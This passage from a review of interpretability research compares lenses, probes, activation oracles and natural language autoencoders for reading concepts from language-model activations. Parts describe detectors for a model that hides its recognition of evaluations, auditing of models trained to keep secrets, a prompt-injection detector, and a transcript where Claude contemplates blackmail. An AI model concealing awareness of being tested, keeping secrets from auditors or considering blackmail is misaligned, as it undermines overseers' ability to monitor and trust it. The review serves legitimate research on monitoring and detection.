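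Gong and colleagues measured this baseline for a similar test on five open models. They shuffled the ranking at each layer, counted hits across the same band of layers as the real test, and got top-ten hit rates between 0.14% and 0.33%. Random ranking clearly doesn't explain success rates in the tens of percent.

A random shuffle is too weak a baseline because lenses don't return random words. For a text about planets, a lens may return all the planets, and "Mars" would then count as a hit whether or not the model represented Mars specifically. Something like this happened in the word-list experiment, where a few animals brought up nearly all the others. A stricter baseline would count how often a related but wrong word, such as "Venus", appears in the top ten on the Mars prompt.

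Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues has a roughly similar control. They told the model to think about a concept while it copied an unrelated sentence, and counted a hit if the concept topped the list at any layer and any position. This rule gives even more chances for a hit than the six prompt sets do, yet the hit rate was about zero when the prompt didn't mention the concept. With the instruction, the concept appeared in a substantial share of trials. Some of these hits came from the mention alone, because mentioning the concept without telling the model to think about it also put it at the top in most trials.

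The readout was much less exact when the model had to silently count the characters in each line. For one line of 40 characters, the list included "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Someone who knew the answer would probably call this list a success, but without knowing it they would have several numbers to choose from. In Claude Opus 4.5, when a number topped the list, it was the true width 14% to 56% of the time, depending on how the instruction was phrased.

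The most convincing control changes one thing in the text and checks that the readout changes accordingly. Gong and colleagues put the same phrase in a sarcastic and a sincere context. Their lens ranked "humour or irony" 3rd in the sarcastic context and 4,930th in the sincere one. This is only one example, but the phrase itself can't explain the difference.

### Names longer than one token

All six prompt sets use single-token intermediates, which are the easiest case for a lens. Gurnee and colleagues wrote another 126 multihop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens but got sharply worse as the intermediates got longer, and averaging the scores of a word's tokens didn't help. Its closest output for "photosynthesis" was "phot". On a transcript in which Claude contemplates blackmail, it gave "black", which a reader could easily mistake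 for the colour.

The template lens, whose directions come from passages leading up to each word, performed about the same at all four lengths. On single-token words it was about as good as the Jacobian lens, slightly worse on these prompts and slightly better on an older set of 50. But it can only report words on its list, and each word takes a few hundred runs of the model to add. A small set of words also ranked near the top on many unrelated transcripts, so Gurnee and colleagues filtered them out. They also found that the word the model actually produced next was in the top ten of the lens's final-layer readout only 67% of the time, although the final layer should be the easiest to read.

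Gong and colleagues tried to avoid the fixed list. Their *Concept Lens* works in two stages:

1. It takes high-ranking tokens from an ordinary lens as possible first tokens of a name. It gives each one to the model together with the original prompt, and the model completes the name. From "black" and a prompt about an object whose gravity traps light, the model can get to "black hole".
2. It puts each candidate into a fixed, neutral prompt that asks the model to remember the concept, and records the activations that follow. From these it derives a direction for the whole name, and it ranks the names by how closely their directions match the activation under study.

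Gong and colleagues tested the methods on 2,400 prompts with unspoken intermediate concepts several tokens long. On average, the Concept Lens placed the right concept in its top ten in 36.6% of cases when its first stage used the Jacobian lens, and in 54.5% when it used the R-lens. The template lens scored 21.7%, but it could not have scored much higher because its list contained only 25.7% of the answers, even after Gong and colleagues had expanded it to 38,400 entries. When they added the right answer to every method's candidates, the template lens scored 67.5% to 80.8%, depending on the model, and the Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens scored 80.2% to 98.8%. The gap was under three points on the two largest models. Most of the difference in the main result therefore comes from whether the right name is among the candidates.

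The first stage also makes the result harder to interpret because it shows the model the original prompt, so the model may be solving the riddle again from the text. Given both the prompt and the correct first token, it completed the name in 89.9% of cases. Only the second stage ties the answer to the activation, so the scores with the right answer supplied are better evidence of how well the method reads the activation than the headline figures. The method's main advantage may be that it is faster and cheaper to prepare. Gong and colleagues needed 0.1 hours on one GPU to prepare it for a 27-billion-parameter model, against 20 to 30 hours and at least $1,500 in API fees for the template lens.

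### What a high probe score can hide

Probe results usually come as an *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

By this measure, probes for false statements look excellent. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained linear probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On four datasets with about 400 answers each, half of them false, the best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 1.000. Small neural networks never beat the linear probes by more than 0.01. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, explain why linear probes are enough. True and false answers differed mainly by a shift along one direction, and detection fell to chance when they removed that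 direction. Logistic regression reached 0.952, and none of the twelve more elaborate designs they tried did meaningfully better.

In Aiersilan's experiment, however, the benchmark supplied both the true and the false answers, and the probe had to tell them apart. The models hadn't hallucinated the false ones, whereas a detector in real use has to detect when the model itself is about to make an error. As Aiersilan points out, rival methods that sample several answers and check whether they agree scored close to 0.5 because they don't use the supplied answer.

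The linear probes may also be picking up an accidental cue. On HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with machine-written false ones, they scored at least 0.997. But a much cruder measure, how widely the model's first block spreads its attention, scored 0.866 to 0.941, even though that block comes too early in the model to do much fact-checking. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer, but an equally possible explanation is that the false answers differ in length or wording.

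In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks*, in which the experimenter assigns labels to words at random and trains a probe to predict them. If the probe learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy reflects its capacity to memorise more than it reflects the model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses three related controls, training one probe on the untrained model, another on the prompt's tokens alone, and a third on random numbers. The token-only probe would help settle the HaluEval question because it shows how accurate a classifier can be using only the surface of the text.

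Answer length has confounded many detectors of wrong answers. Braun and colleagues found that counting the tokens a reasoning model generated predicted its errors with an AUROC of 68.6%, because models tend to write more when they are going wrong. *Feature-Gaps*, which uses a direction fitted on labelled data, scored 68.8%. Among answers of similar length, the score for token count fell to 52.4% and the score for Feature-Gaps fell by 5.5 points.

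A probe can also reliably separate two groups of texts without detecting what its name suggests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reliably separates test prompts from ordinary ones in six models. If the probe detected whatever leads a model to remark that it is being tested, prompts with higher probe scores should produce more such remarks, but the correlation within a fixed pool of prompts never exceeded 0.17. The low correlation doesn't prove that the probe is wrong, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. But the AUROC for separating the two kinds of prompt would be the same if the probe had only learned which dataset each prompt came from.

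Even an accurate probe may fail at token positions it wasn't trained on. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that directions fitted at the last token of a text were less accurate when applied to every token, with the highest score used as the score for the whole text. Someone who wants to scan a long document for a concept would have to fit the direction on tokens at all positions, or at least test it on them.

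### Rewording the question, or just asking

If a model can identify a statement as false, it should still be able to do so when the statement contains a few typos. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on ten models from four families. They added spelling mistakes, negated the statements, put them in the word order Yoda uses in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was for the model using *perplexity*, which is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict.

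One study compared a linear and a nonlinear probe with *P(True)*, which asks the model whether a statement is true and uses the probability it gives to each answer. On simple statements in their original wording, all three methods reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. All three got worse as the wording became more unusual, but P(True) was more sensitive to the change, with a standardised slope of −0.64 compared with about −0.45 for the two probes.

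Haller and colleagues trained new probes on the altered statements. If they had trained the probes on clean text and tested them on altered text, as in an ordinary test of generalisation, a failure might only have meant that the probes had learned the wrong direction. But even probes trained on the altered wording performed worse, which suggests that the model's own representation of truth had become less distinct. Some decline is unavoidable, since enough typos will make any statement unreadable, but the decline also appeared when the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly on the benchmark.

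*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a different result on medical questions. A probe beat P(True) by 0.05 on Gemma 2 2B and by 0.04 on Gemma 3 4B. The two methods tied on Llama 3 8B and were within 0.01 of each other on Qwen2.5 7B. On these two larger models, P(True) varied less than the probe with the style of the question (0.063 versus 0.095). One likely reason is that this probe was trained on textbook wording and tested on other styles, while Haller and colleagues gave their probe new examples each time.

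For larger models, a direct question may be nearly as good as a probe when the knowledge is easy to report. The probe still has the practical advantage of working at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. P(True) does much worse when the model judges its own long reasoning. In Braun and colleagues' tests on three reasoning models, its average AUROC was 56.7%, not far above guessing.

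### Probes and lenses on the same task

These scores come from different tests, so a lens's pass@k can't be compared directly with a probe's AUROC. A lens gets credit only if the right word ranks above nearly the entire vocabulary, while a probe only has to score one text above another. *Learning to Read Out* narrows this difference by giving each task a correct answer token and a wrong one and checking which scores higher, ignoring all other tokens. A lens could pass this test with both tokens ranked near 5,000, in which case it could be used to detect the concept, but someone reading its top words wouldn't see it.

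Few studies have scored a trained probe and a lens on the same labelled cases. The smallest, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, tests whether the internal state of the model Minerva-7B still contained the truth in 29 cases where the model made an error. In layers 19 to 29, the Jacobian lens found the truth in 25 cases and a linear probe in 14, a statistically significant difference. The probe also raised a false alarm on 5 of 20 control cases. However, those layers suit the lens and not the probe, whose accuracy there was only 0.61. At layer 10, where the probe reached the accuracy of 0.77 mentioned earlier, it found the truth in 18 cases and the difference was no longer significant. With only 29 cases, this can't establish that the two methods are equally good.

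Braun and colleagues' tests are larger, with 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The task is to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. Besides their combined score, they give results for the token directions for doubt alone. These are the AUROCs, in percent, among answers of similar length:

| Method | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.5 | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token directions for doubt, alone | 66.3 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
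| Feature-Gaps (direction fitted on labelled data) | 66.2 | 63.5 | 60.2 |
| Next-token uncertainty, alone | 66.1 | 68.9 | 62.6 |
| P(True) | 53.2 | 60.7 | 53.0 |
| Token directions × next-token uncertainty | 68.4 | 71.0 | 68.3 |

The directions taken from words match the fitted direction on one model and beat it on two, without using any labelled answers. This is probably the best result so far for replacing a probe with a lens, but the comparison did not use the strongest possible probe. Feature-Gaps fits its direction to the contrast between honest and dishonest representations, and a probe trained directly on right and wrong answers might do better on the benchmark those answers came from. However, Braun and colleagues report that their score transfers to new benchmarks more reliably than supervised methods. The results are also modest, since 67% means that a wrong answer gets a higher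 doubt score than a right one about two times out of three.

Both methods did badly in the most thorough comparison. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether any detector can tell when a model has recognised a test without saying so. Labels are hard to get because asking the model changes the situation, and the source of a prompt doesn't show how the model interpreted it. The team therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to label its own responses. They first fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated, then trained it to stop discussing tests, or the sign, in its reasoning.

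The sign mostly behaved as intended. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8% of real user chats. It appeared on 5.0% of requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, and on 94.3% of them when the system prompt included a statement that this was an evaluation.

They fitted all the detectors on the original model, so that none could learn what § meant:

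- Four of the ten linear probes were differences of means between prompts about evaluation and prompts about deployment. The other six learned from the original model's reasoning, which another model had labelled for remarks about being tested.
- The 22 Jacobian-lens readouts added up the probability that the lens gave to words about evaluation, sometimes subtracting the figure for words about deployment or for unrelated words.
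- Activation oracles, a kind of text readout, answered a direct question about whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment.

Each detector used the activations at 11 points before the sign appeared to predict whether it would appear. None did so reliably, and the results were not consistently better than chance.

The labels are imperfect, which makes the detectors look somewhat worse than they are. On a set of prompts about misbehaving agents, the model added § only 0.4% of the time, even when the system prompt said explicitly that it was being evaluated. A high detector score on those prompts would count as an error, perhaps wrongly. At the earliest reading points, the model may not have recognised anything yet. The fine-tuning could also have moved the relevant directions away from the ones the detectors use, a problem for anyone monitoring a model that keeps changing.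 None of these problems favours either the lens or the probe. Still, the task should have been fairly easy, since the model was mostly reacting to obvious signs of an exam question.

Some studies combine the two methods, so their results don't show how well either works alone. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) tests a Jacobian-lens detector for prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in a text that a model reads. It records whether words such as "fake", "injection" and "poison" appear in the lens's top ten, along with their ranks and some control readings. The reported score comes from a logistic regression trained on those features from 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts. The detector is therefore a probe that takes the lens's output as its input, and its accuracy wouldn't show how often a person reading the word list would notice the attack.

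### Encoded, but perhaps not used

Success in any of these tests shows only that the model encodes the information, even where the test seems to show that the model uses it. On the Mars prompt, finding "Mars" doesn't establish that the model used it to get to "red". The model might have learned the answer as a fixed association with the wording, and it might encode "Mars" only because the text is about planets.

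The same uncertainty affects the misses because, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, the model may never represent the concept a prompt seems to require. If the model took a shortcut, the lens is right not to show the concept, but the test marks it wrong. A lens's true accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than its pass@k.

Among the probe results, Lee and colleagues' experiment comes closest to showing that the model uses the signal a probe detects. When they removed the main direction, the classifier's detection fell to chance. This locates the signal but doesn't show whether the model would have answered differently without it.

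## Experiments in which the probe and the word disagree

If a lens could replace a probe, the word for a property should appear in the readout when, and only when, a text has that property. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes experiments on Claude in which the word is missing even though the text has the property, and others in which the word appears even though the text lacks it. A smaller study of the Italian model Minerva-7B compares a lens with a probe on the same wrong answers.

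### JavaScript that the model imagines as Python

If a user asks a model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript is Python, and the Jacobian lens then gives "python", there are two possible explanations. The instruction may have changed how the model represents the code, so that its activations resemble those for real Python. Or the model may still represent the code as JavaScript and also be ready to output the word "Python".

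Gurnee and colleagues tried to tell these apart with four kinds of stimulus, 24 of each:

- a JavaScript snippet to imagine as Python
- a present-tense sentence to imagine in the past tense
- a noun to imagine as a verb
- a lowercase word to imagine in capitals

Each kind of stimulus had real counterparts, such as snippets of actual Python. At the stimulus tokens, the researchers measured how strongly the lens favoured the property's name. They also measured the score of a probe for the property, after removing the J-space component of the probe's direction. Otherwise, the probe could have responded to the word "Python" rather than to the code.

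The instruction raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but left the probe near its baseline, whereas real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. So the model did not come to represent the JavaScript as Python, at least outside the J-space. Real examples did not always bring the word up in the lens, either. When the model read a past-tense sentence, "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking, as in the invented past-tense example earlier.

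Both readings are accurate here, because the code is JavaScript and the model's internal state also represents Python. The probe would be better for finding Python files in a large collection. The lens would pick out JavaScript files when the model's internal state represented Python, and if programming languages behave like tense, it would also miss some real Python files. The lens would be better for checking whether the model had followed the instruction, because what remained of the probe barely responded to the instruction.

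An ordinary probe would probably separate the real from the imagined less cleanly, because it keeps its J-space component, which might well respond to the instruction. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model uses the part of the activation that the probe detects. Testing that requires a behaviour that depends on the property.

### Using a property without naming it

In their paired-question tests, Gurnee and colleagues put two different questions before the same passage. One asks the model to predict the next word, which it can do well only by taking some property of the passage into account. The other asks it to name that property. Because the passage is identical, any difference in the readout at its tokens must come from the question.

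One passage leads up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens's top ten at any token of the passage. When asked for the part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related words appeared at three tokens. With another passage, "past" appeared only when the question asked when the events took place. The names of the other four properties (dialect, register, grammatical number and tone) appeared at few or no tokens until the question asked for them, although the model's next words always fitted. For instance, it continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

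Six passages are too few to say how often this happens. The line-length experiment makes a similar comparison on 11 passages and also tests what the model uses. Each passage has line breaks at a regular width, and the model had to continue the passage, state the line length, or give the first letter of that number. It did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial.

Gurnee and colleagues counted the tokens at which a two-digit number or a number word was in the lens's top three. There were almost none when the model continued the passage, more when it had to state the length, and most when it had to give the first letter, even though it never wrote a number in that task. The model seems to put the count into this form when it has to do something further with it, since being about to say a number doesn't explain these results.

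They then swapped the token directions for numbers in the forties with those for the corresponding numbers in the sixties. In the earlier example, the stated length changed from 46 to 65 (an exact swap would have given 66) and its first letter changed from F to S, but the line breaks stayed where they were. The same pattern appeared in the other passages.

If neither "46" nor "66" is active, swapping them changes the activation very little, so the model should break lines where it did before. The unchanged line breaks are therefore limited evidence, but they do rule out the possibility that the model was using a "46" too weak to reach the top three.

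This experiment did not include a probe. The evidence that the model encodes a count is that it breaks its lines in the right place, and Gurnee and colleagues say earlier work found that language models represent line length. A fitted probe could probably detect the count, although the model might be tracking something slightly different, such as how close the line is to its limit.

The model was keeping track of the line in the continuation task, even though the readout didn't show it. A word's absence from the readout doesn't show that the model lacks the information, or even that it isn't using it.

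The user can bring the word into the readout by asking the model a question. But they have to think of the question first, just as they would have to think of a concept to probe for, and the lens was supposed to make that unnecessary. They also get the model's answer, so the readout is then useful mainly if they have some reason to distrust that answer.

### A word in the readout that the task doesn't use

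The experiment on the language of a passage produced the opposite error. Gurnee and colleagues used eight passages whose language is obvious but never stated, with four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it (which they call flexible inference), continuing the passage, and saying whether the passage switches language partway through. The name of the language appeared in the readout at about the same rate in all four.

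They then swapped that language's token direction for another's. These are the results for the Spanish passage, with three of the flexible-inference questions:

| Task | Normal answer | After swapping "Spanish" and "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
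| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (with a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across the eight passages, the answers to the naming and flexible-inference tasks changed to match the swap on essentially every trial. The swap had little effect on the answers to the other two tasks.

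The result for the inserted sentence is weaker evidence than it seems. A swap exchanges two languages, so if the model had both "Spanish" and "French" active, it would still have two different languages afterwards and "Yes" would still be the right answer. The continuation result doesn't have this problem, but Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the question tokens, so the model could still get "Spanish" from the passage through attention. The swap therefore shows that the continuation doesn't depend on the word at the question tokens, a slightly weaker result than showing that it doesn't depend on the word at all. However, the model could also attend to the passage in the naming task, and there the swap did change its answer.

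Whether a word matters can also depend on the layer. In another of their examples, the model needed the token directions in earlier layers to avoid mentioning a concept. Naming the concept required the token directions in later layers but not those in earlier ones.

A word in the readout is therefore weak evidence that the text has the corresponding property, or that the model is using that property for its current task. For example, "python" appears for JavaScript that the model is only imagining as Python. The distinction between representing a property and using it matters when trying to change a model's behavior, because editing "Spanish" at those tokens would change what Claude reports about the passage, but not the language it goes on writing in.

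### How many features have a word

The SAE analysis mentioned earlier suggests that tense, part of speech and line length are not unusual cases. At most about 15% of the features considered pointed clearly at a few tokens, and the rest were mostly for syntax and bookkeeping, much like these properties. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features by scoring each one's direction against the whole vocabulary and computing the *kurtosis* of the scores, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from all the others. A feature about spiders should have high kurtosis, because a few tokens should score far above the rest. For a feature that marks the end of a clause, the scores may look much like those of a random direction.

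The 15% figure is a share of features. An SAE can split one grammatical property into many features, and a different SAE would split it differently, so the figure doesn't mean that a lens misses 85% of the information that matters.

The features without a clear word also seem to have less influence on the next step of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to different directions. In the middle layers, its response to token directions rose to about ten times its response to random ones. Among SAE features, the response was strongest for those with the highest kurtosis, while the half with the lowest kurtosis got about the same response as random directions. This is some evidence that the words cover more of what matters than the number of features suggests. But these are typical responses for groups of features, measured one direction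 at a time, and a few neurons could still depend heavily on a feature that has little effect on most of the block. Some part of the model must use the character count, because the model breaks its lines in the right place.

### Minerva-7B: a name and a truth value

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, published in September 2026, compares the two kinds of direction when a model gives a false answer. It used 125 prompts in Italian, presenting a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. When the prompt presupposed the falsehood in a question about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", Minerva-7B answered as if the falsehood were true for 18 of the 25 facts. The other four ways, such as citing an invented source, produced one to four errors each.

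The lens had the true answer in its top ten in 25 of the 29 errors. The study takes this to mean that the model knew the truth and suppressed it, but the lens may just have been listing candidates. On a question about the Mona Lisa, it gave several painters in the early layers, and "Paris" might appear for almost any prompt that mentions the capital of France. The study reports the probe's false alarms on prompts with true premises but doesn't report the lens's, so we can't tell how often this happens.

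The ablations are better evidence. For each of the 25 cases, the study removed one direction from layers 19 to 29 and had the model answer again:

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Answers changed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| The false name ("London") | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| The true name ("Paris") | 0 | 12 |
| An unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| A random direction | 0 | 7 |
| The probe's direction | 0 | 3 |

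Two people judged the answers produced after removing the false name or the random direction, without knowing which had been removed. Removing the false name also partly corrected five answers and made three worse. Removing the true name disturbed about half of the answers without correcting any, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the 11 corrections. A separate check on 116 prompts that the model had answered correctly showed that the procedure does remove the name it targets. The true name disappeared from 99 of the answers when its direction was removed, and from three when a random direction was removed.

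The study's test can't really establish that the probe detects a real representation with no control over the answer, which is the conclusion the study draws from the last row of the table. The probe learned to tell true premises from false ones, so its direction stands for something like "this premise is false". A model that used this signal would presumably use it to correct the user, so removing it should cause more errors, but the study looked for fewer. A fairer test would remove the direction on prompts where the model does correct the falsehood, or strengthen it on prompts where it doesn't. The study also removed the direction only in the later layers, where the probe was much less accurate than at layer 10.

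The two directions also provide different information. The probe can flag a false premise on a subject that nobody has listed, but it can't supply the right answer. The lens can show both "London" and "Paris" without marking either as false, so choosing which name to remove in the study required already knowing the answer.

The study also has only 25 cases, all from one model, and 18 of them present the falsehood in the same way. It used a lens fitted on only 100 sequences, a tenth of the usual number.

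The Jacobian correction hardly mattered for the ablations. Removing the false name's direction restored the right name in 13 cases when the direction came from the Jacobian lens and in 12 when it came from the logit lens, according to an automatic check that was more lenient than the human judges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the logit lens as little use for interventions. That seems too strong, at least for the later layers of a model this size.

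### Would a better vocabulary close the gap?

One could blame these failures on the present vocabulary rather than on the idea of reading activations as words, and some disagreements do come from missing names. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that "photo" in a readout could stand for photoperiodism or for many other words. The Minerva study had to exclude 15 test items from its results because each contained a name that took several tokens.

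Directions for whole phrases can recover part of what is missing. Gong and colleagues tested theirs on 500 words that are normally single tokens. They split each word in two ("airport" became "air" and "port"), built a direction from the pieces, and checked which of the 500 original token directions it matched best. It matched the right one 98.0% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model. The token direction of the first piece, or the average of both pieces' directions, matched the right one at most 66.8% of the time.

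Phrases can also make a readout easier to interpret. Gong and colleagues gave a model two similar puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, but their readout included "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory puzzle and "youngest person" for the consistent one.

Reading more of the existing vocabulary can also help. In Donnelly and colleagues' experiment on whether a model has recognised a test, a longer word list raised the lens's median AUROC across four benchmarks from 0.531 to 0.717, measured at the header that opens the model's turn. The score rose from 0.676 to 0.821 on real user chats but stayed near chance, at 0.516, on one benchmark. The better readout was also a difference between two word lists, so the extra words may not account for all of the improvement.

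There is some evidence that the model has more word-like directions than its vocabulary has tokens. In the earlier middle layers, the next feed-forward block responded more strongly to the highest-kurtosis SAE features than to the token directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the directions the model uses, because a token direction has to fit a single token. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, which studies models that process images as well as text, similarly gives each visual concept a set of token directions, since the same thing can have several names.

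However, missing names can't explain the experiments on tense, part of speech and line length. "Past", "adjective" and "46" all have token directions, and the same lens detected them on the same passages when only the task was changed, so that the model had to report them. Adding phrases with directions built like the template lens's wouldn't obviously help either, because those directions detect what the model is about to output, and a model reading a past-tense story isn't usually about to output "past tense".

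A larger vocabulary also doesn't prevent the readout from including words the model isn't using. When Claude continued the passage, "Spanish" was in the readout but irrelevant to the continuation, and a more precise phrase such as "text written in Spanish" could be just as irrelevant.

The lens's vocabulary could also include directions for the properties themselves. Someone could fit a difference-of-means direction to past-tense and present-tense passages and enter it as "past tense". It should then respond to past-tense text whether or not anyone had asked about the tense. But this direction would be an ordinary probe and take the same work to build, and SAE features would still need someone to label them. Extending the vocabulary this way to cover syntax, formatting and anything else that a model uses without naming it would therefore still require mapping concept directions.

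## Readouts in whole sentences, and whether they read or guess

A lens can only return entries from a predefined list, whereas a text readout uses another language model to describe the activation in free-form sentences. But that model can write a plausible description while using little information from the activation, so the main difficulty is telling how much of the description comes from the activation.

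### Asking questions about an activation

The earliest text readouts, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), required no training. A researcher runs a model on a text and stores one activation, usually from the last token, then runs a second copy of the model on a new prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of that prompt's activations with the stored one. The copy continues the prompt as if the stored activation had come from the new prompt.

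LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced later that year, trains the second copy to answer questions. The training data come from chats in which a system prompt gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The copy receives activations from the chat and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the correct answer comes from the system prompt.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained on about a million examples of more varied kinds. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, such as "Is this statement true?". They also had the oracle predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations it was given, a task for which any text can supply examples. To insert an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token in an early layer:

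$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as $h$, so the oracle can take activations from any layer, or differences between activations, without further adjustment. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on four auditing tasks, three of which use models trained to keep a secret. The oracles matched or beat every earlier method that reads a model's internals, including pipelines built on the logit lens and on SAEs. On three of the four tasks, they also matched or beat the best method of any kind. None of these comparisons included a trained probe. In a small side experiment on detecting hallucinations, simply prompting a model also worked well.

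### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

An oracle can only learn from questions whose answers a researcher already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by scoring a description on whether someone could rebuild the activation from it. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the target:

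1. The *verbaliser* receives one activation $h$ in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
2. The *reconstructor*, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, reads the explanation and outputs a vector $\hat h$. It never receives $h$ or the original text.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write the kinds of explanation that led to small errors.

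They report the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly. The NLAs they evaluated for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require the explanation to be readable. In early runs that started from unmodified copies, the text sometimes became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The team therefore first fine-tunes both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to say what a language model "must be 'thinking' about" at the end of a snippet. This fine-tuning alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. It also means that the way explanations describe the model's expectations or plans began as Claude's guesses about another model. Reinforcement learning then favours whichever parts of those descriptions help to rebuild the activation.

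The explanations became more informative during training, though some gains were small. For Claude Opus 4.6, a grader that read only the explanations answered 83% of classification questions correctly before reinforcement learning and 86% after. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model given the full input would probably score highly on all of these tests, so they use the scores only to compare NLAs with one another. They also compared the explanations with SAE features and found that the two generally agreed, but they did not run a probe on the same questions.

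### Phrases and a frozen reconstructor

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more restricted design, the *oracle lens*, which builds on the template lens and its directions for listed words. Gurnee and colleagues trained a reconstructor to produce such a direction for any phrase and then froze it. After that, they trained an oracle to propose phrases $p_1, \dots, p_K$ whose directions $d(p_i)$ add up to something close to the activation:

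$$h \approx a_1 d(p_1) + \dots + a_K d(p_K), \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The result is a short list of phrases, such as ten of four tokens each. In Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases explain on average 31% of the *whitened* variance of activations from the assistant's turns. Whitening rescales the activation space so that every direction varies equally and a few highly variable directions don't dominate the score. The 31% therefore can't be compared directly with an NLA's 60% to 80%, although Gurnee and colleagues say that the oracle lens reconstructs activations considerably less well.

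They expect it to confabulate less in return. An NLA's reconstructor is trained alongside the verbaliser, so the two can converge on wording that is false but helps reconstruction, whereas a frozen reconstructor can't adapt to the oracle's wording. This is still a suspicion, because they give examples of the oracle lens's output but no error rate. Their trained oracle isn't public, so Gong and colleagues had to use a public version for Qwen3.6-27B when they compared the oracle lens with their own lens for phrases.

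### Could the describer answer without the activation?

Suppose a describer reports that the currency of the country mentioned in a text is the dollar. It may have read "dollar" from the activation, or it may have read only "United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. In the second case, the researcher has learned nothing about the target model that she couldn't have learned by reading the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information *privileged* if it is available from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs. They ran experiments to test whether text readouts provide any.

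The first test used six question sets from earlier work, covering facts such as currencies and athletes' sports. For the baseline, the model received the original text and the question but no activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, this baseline averaged 64%, the same as a describer trained on LatentQA, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 68%, the LatentQA describer 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that a describer reads anything beyond the text.

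They also trained a separate model, the inverter, to recover the text from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer the questions from the recovered text. This method matched the LatentQA describer on most of the six sets when the inverter received the activations of every token. The activations evidently contain enough of the text for a describer to answer by recovering it first, though the result doesn't establish that describers do this.

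Li and colleagues' most direct test used invented people. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies that included each person's country, favourite food and four other attributes, then gave it only a name. The describer was never given the biographies. When the attributes fitted the names' apparent origins, the describer named the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the attributes among the people, and to zero when they used entirely made-up attributes. With activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, the describer's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model had learned.

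They then taught the describer the made-up facts as well and varied whether the target model knew them. These are averages over the six attributes:

| Method | Target knew the facts | Target did not know them |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 35% | 37% |
| Describer trained on LatentQA | 24% | 27% |
| Logistic-regression probe | 25% | not tested |

A describer that used only information in the activation should have scored about zero in the last column, but both describers scored at least as high there as they did with a target that had learned the facts. Lucky guesses account for part of these scores, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and Patchscopes had one attempt per layer.

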